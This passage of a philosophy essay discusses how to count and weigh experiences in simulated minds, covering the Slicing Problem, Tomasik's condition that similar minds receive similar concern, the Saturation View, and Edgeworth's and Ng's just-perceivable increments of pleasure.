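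Schwitzgebel and Nelson defend the weaker claim that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number, whether or not fractions are the best way to describe it. They imagine joining two brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. If the number fell from two to one at a particular connection, a tiny physical change would make an enormous difference. People object that nobody can imagine being something between one subject and two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that imagining this would require imagining one definite way it feels, and in such a case there isn't one.

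### The Slicing Problem

A thought experiment called the Slicing Problem adds an on/off switch to a case like Bostrom's. Its computer runs on water, with a flowing stream standing for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In one kind of gate, two streams collide and fall into an output pipe, while a single stream shoots past it into a drain, so the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the drain and the output pipe are swapped, the output is 1 only if exactly one input is 1. With enough of these gates, and a regular pulse of water as a clock, the machine could in principle run any program, including the one that simulates the woman.

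Pressing the switch pushes thin sheets, parallel to the flow, into every pipe and gate. Each half of the machine now does the whole computation with half the water, and dye on one side doesn't reach the other. Pressing the switch again pulls the sheets out and merges the halves.

Under Duplication, the switch doubles the number of experiences. If the pipes were wide enough, ten rounds of slicing would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 experiences from the same amount of water. People who expect the amount of experience to depend on the amount of matter find this hard to accept.

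Under Unification, slicing alone changes nothing, but the problem returns once the slices differ:

- If any difference creates a new experience, someone could disturb each slice slightly and get 1,024 experiences anyway.
- If the difference has to reach a threshold, a new experience still appears suddenly when it does.
- If the new experience arrives by fractions, it is unclear which slice the extra fraction belongs to, since each slice differs from the other by the same amount.

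The experimenter could also use the sheet to run the two-video case on one machine. She would load the woman's saved state, slice the computer, and send the video of the man to one half and the video of the cat to the other. During the black screen at the start of both videos, there would be two experiences under Duplication and one under Unification. Soon after the black screen ends, there would be two under either view.

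One response to the Slicing Problem is to accept that slicing multiplies experiences. This may be easier to accept than it sounds, because a functionalist would already attribute an experience to each of two thin water computers in separate buildings, and the sliced machine is two thin computers side by side. Tomasik discusses Bostrom's insulated wires in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* and notes that there is no conservation law for consciousness as there is for mass and energy.

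Another response is to deny that computation is sufficient for consciousness. If consciousness depended on the energy in a physical field, for example, each half of a sliced system would have less of it. Some fields might also be impossible to cut into two working copies. This would stop the multiplication, but a field view would still need an explanation of why people's reports match their experiences.

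### Minds that differ only trivially

Unification also has a strange moral consequence. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are simulated people suffering in slightly different ways. If an engineer adjusted their states until they were identical, there would be one experience of suffering instead of three. Someone who wanted to minimise the number of these experiences might even make Carol suffer more so that she matched the other two.

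Most people would say that such small adjustments can't make so large a moral difference. Tomasik doesn't think there is a fact about how much something suffers, as there is about its mass, so people have to choose what to care about. But he says most of us feel that two things that differ only in trivial ways should receive similar concern.

If d(x, y) is the distance between two minds, and c(x) is how much concern x should receive, one way to make the condition precise is:

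|c(x) − c(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y)

Here K is a fixed number that limits how much concern can change for a given difference between two minds. If K is 2 and the minds are 0.01 apart, the concern they receive can differ by at most 0.02. Over 1,000 steps of that size, concern could fall by 20, perhaps from the full amount for a person to nothing for a rock, so the limit doesn't require equal concern for everything that a chain of small changes connects. Tomasik accepts a gradual decline like this. Using numbers he says he is making up, he puts a dog's value within a factor of 2 of a human's, a chicken's within a factor of 4 and an insect's within a factor of 150.

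Tomasik also discusses a stronger principle, which requires *equal* moral weight for two versions of your brain if you can't tell from the inside which one you are. It fits his example of a person and an atom-for-atom copy who wake up on identical tables. But if the principle is applied along a chain of toothaches, each milder than the last by an amount the woman can't detect, the version of her brain in agony gets the same weight as the version with no pain. The condition about similar concern avoids this result. Tomasik himself came to doubt the stronger principle because it is unclear what counts as being able to tell, especially for someone who can't speak or move.

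Applying the weaker condition requires deciding which differences are trivial. Tomasik thinks only emotional experience matters morally. On this view, having read the last Harry Potter book makes no difference to how much your feelings matter, except through any emotions the book gave you. What the simulated woman learns about tomatoes is likewise trivial, however many cells it changes, but a change in a few cells is not trivial if it turns a mild toothache into agony. A suitable distance would therefore have to ignore most of the differences that distances between brain states measure.

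Tomasik also treats similarity between minds as partly a matter of judgement. Someone who doesn't care about computers could call the difference between a brain and its simulation large. Under the condition, they would still have to use the same distance in other cases, so the condition can expose inconsistency even if it can't determine who deserves concern.

Similar concern for each mind also doesn't tell us how to add minds up. The simulated woman's brain with one cell left out is almost the same system as the whole brain. If the whole brain and every version missing one cell counted separately, her toothache would count billions of times. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* concludes that if everything is physical, there are either many subjects near you with almost the same experiences as yours, or many things that are not quite conscious but matter about as much. Reducing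 Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* imagines a mind made up of everyone in China and asks whether "China minus one person" would have its own ethical weight. A natural reply is that systems that share nearly all their parts shouldn't count separately. This reply wouldn't reduce the weight of two simulations on separate computers, because they share no parts, however similar they are.

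### When near-duplicates are worth less

MacAskill and Christian Tarsney are developing a theory that gives distances between experiences a larger role. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) starts from the idea that a world with many kinds of excellent life is better than one that repeats the single best life.

The theory places every type of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. A pleasant experience lights up its own location and a small area around it. More pleasure gives more light, but each addition adds less light than the last. In a simplified version, a total of x units of pleasure in one region gives it a brightness of x / (x + 1). If two experiences each contribute 1 unit to the same region, its brightness is 2/3. If they light separate regions, the total brightness is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

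In the version MacAskill prefers, the losses from repetition matter only when there are a huge number of near-duplicates, perhaps trillions or more. A second run of the cat video would therefore add almost as much value as the first, whether or not the experimenter changed a pixel. This removes the jump that Unification produces, but it also means that with only two runs, the distance between the man and the cat would hardly matter.

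Elliott Thornley objects that replacing the best life with more varied lives makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the value lies in the overall pattern, and that most people would choose variety within their own lives over repeating their best moment endlessly.

Suffering is a harder problem for the theory. If similar suffering also counts for less and less, then adding more would be only slightly bad once a world had enough of it. MacAskill could let suffering add up without limit, but then a tiny chance of vast suffering could outweigh a near-certainty of a wonderful future. Forethought calls the difficulty of handling very bad worlds the strongest argument against the theory.

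It is also undecided whether the distances should reflect how similar experiences really are, or whether philosophers should choose them to give acceptable moral results. In the second case, no experiment on the simulated woman could show that the distances were wrong.

### Counting steps of pleasure

For someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, most of the difference between the two videos is irrelevant. The woman might enjoy the man's talk exactly as much as the cat's leaps, although almost everything she noticed was different. But two runs of the cat video could differ only in how badly her tooth hurt, and one could be far worse.

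The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit for such comparisons in 1881, the just perceivable increment of pleasure. It applies the idea of the just-noticeable difference to pleasure instead of light or sound. According to *The comparability of subjective scales*, Edgeworth was interested in utility in the sense of how pleasant or unpleasant conscious experiences are. He held that one increment has the same value whoever enjoys it, and considered this a first principle that nobody could prove.

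*Happiness surveys* (Ng, 1996) turned the idea into a questionnaire. In principle, the experimenter could count steps up from a neutral point, where pleasure and pain balance. If the cat minute was 12 steps above neutral and the man's minute was 9, the cat minute was better by 3 steps.

Ng had earlier tried to derive Edgeworth's principle from a more basic one. He argued that if at least half of a group prefer one outcome and nobody prefers the other, the first outcome is better for the group. Suppose a change gives Ann one noticeable step of pleasure and takes slightly less than one step from Ben. Ann prefers the change, and Ben doesn't notice his loss, so the change is an improvement. The same is true if Ben gains a step and Ann loses slightly less than one. Each person's step must therefore be worth at least as much as any loss just short of the other's step, which is possible only if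 the two steps have equal value.

The main objection is that nobody can compare pleasures between people. The economist Lionel Robbins regarded such comparisons as unscientific. Ng replies that we can be practically certain that one person's wish to avoid falling into boiling water is thousands of times stronger than another person's wish to avoid an ant bite. This example is convincing, but it shows only that rough comparisons are possible, not that noticeable steps are the right unit. Suppose Ann can distinguish 20 steps between neutral and her greatest pleasure, and Ben only 10. Ann's greatest pleasure may be twice as strong as Ben's, or she may just be better at noticing small changes.

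Ng's derivation doesn't settle this, because it ignores losses that people don't notice. If the change that favours Ann happens ten times, and Ben loses 0.9 of a step each time, Ann gains 10 steps and Ben loses 9. Ben would certainly notice that total. If each of his steps contains more pleasure than each of Ann's, the ten changes could leave the two of them worse off overall, even though the derivation counts each one as an improvement.

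The experimenter doesn't have to compare different people, since both runs start with the same simulated woman. But the experimenter would still have to assume that all of her steps are equally large, and even for colours, adding up small steps overstates large differences.

Asking her to rate each minute from 0 to 10 would be simpler, but the steps between points on the scale would also have to be equal. *A Happy Probability (2024)* reviews the evidence on whether people use happiness scales evenly and in the same way as each other. It concludes that any departures are probably too small to change many practical conclusions, though it recommends more research. If the woman rated the man's minute 4 and the cat's 7, the experimenter could reasonably say that the cat's minute was 3 points more pleasant. To tell whether the man's minute was pleasant, the experimenter would also need to know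 her neutral rating. Many people would use 5, but someone who grew up with a pass mark of 60% might use 6.
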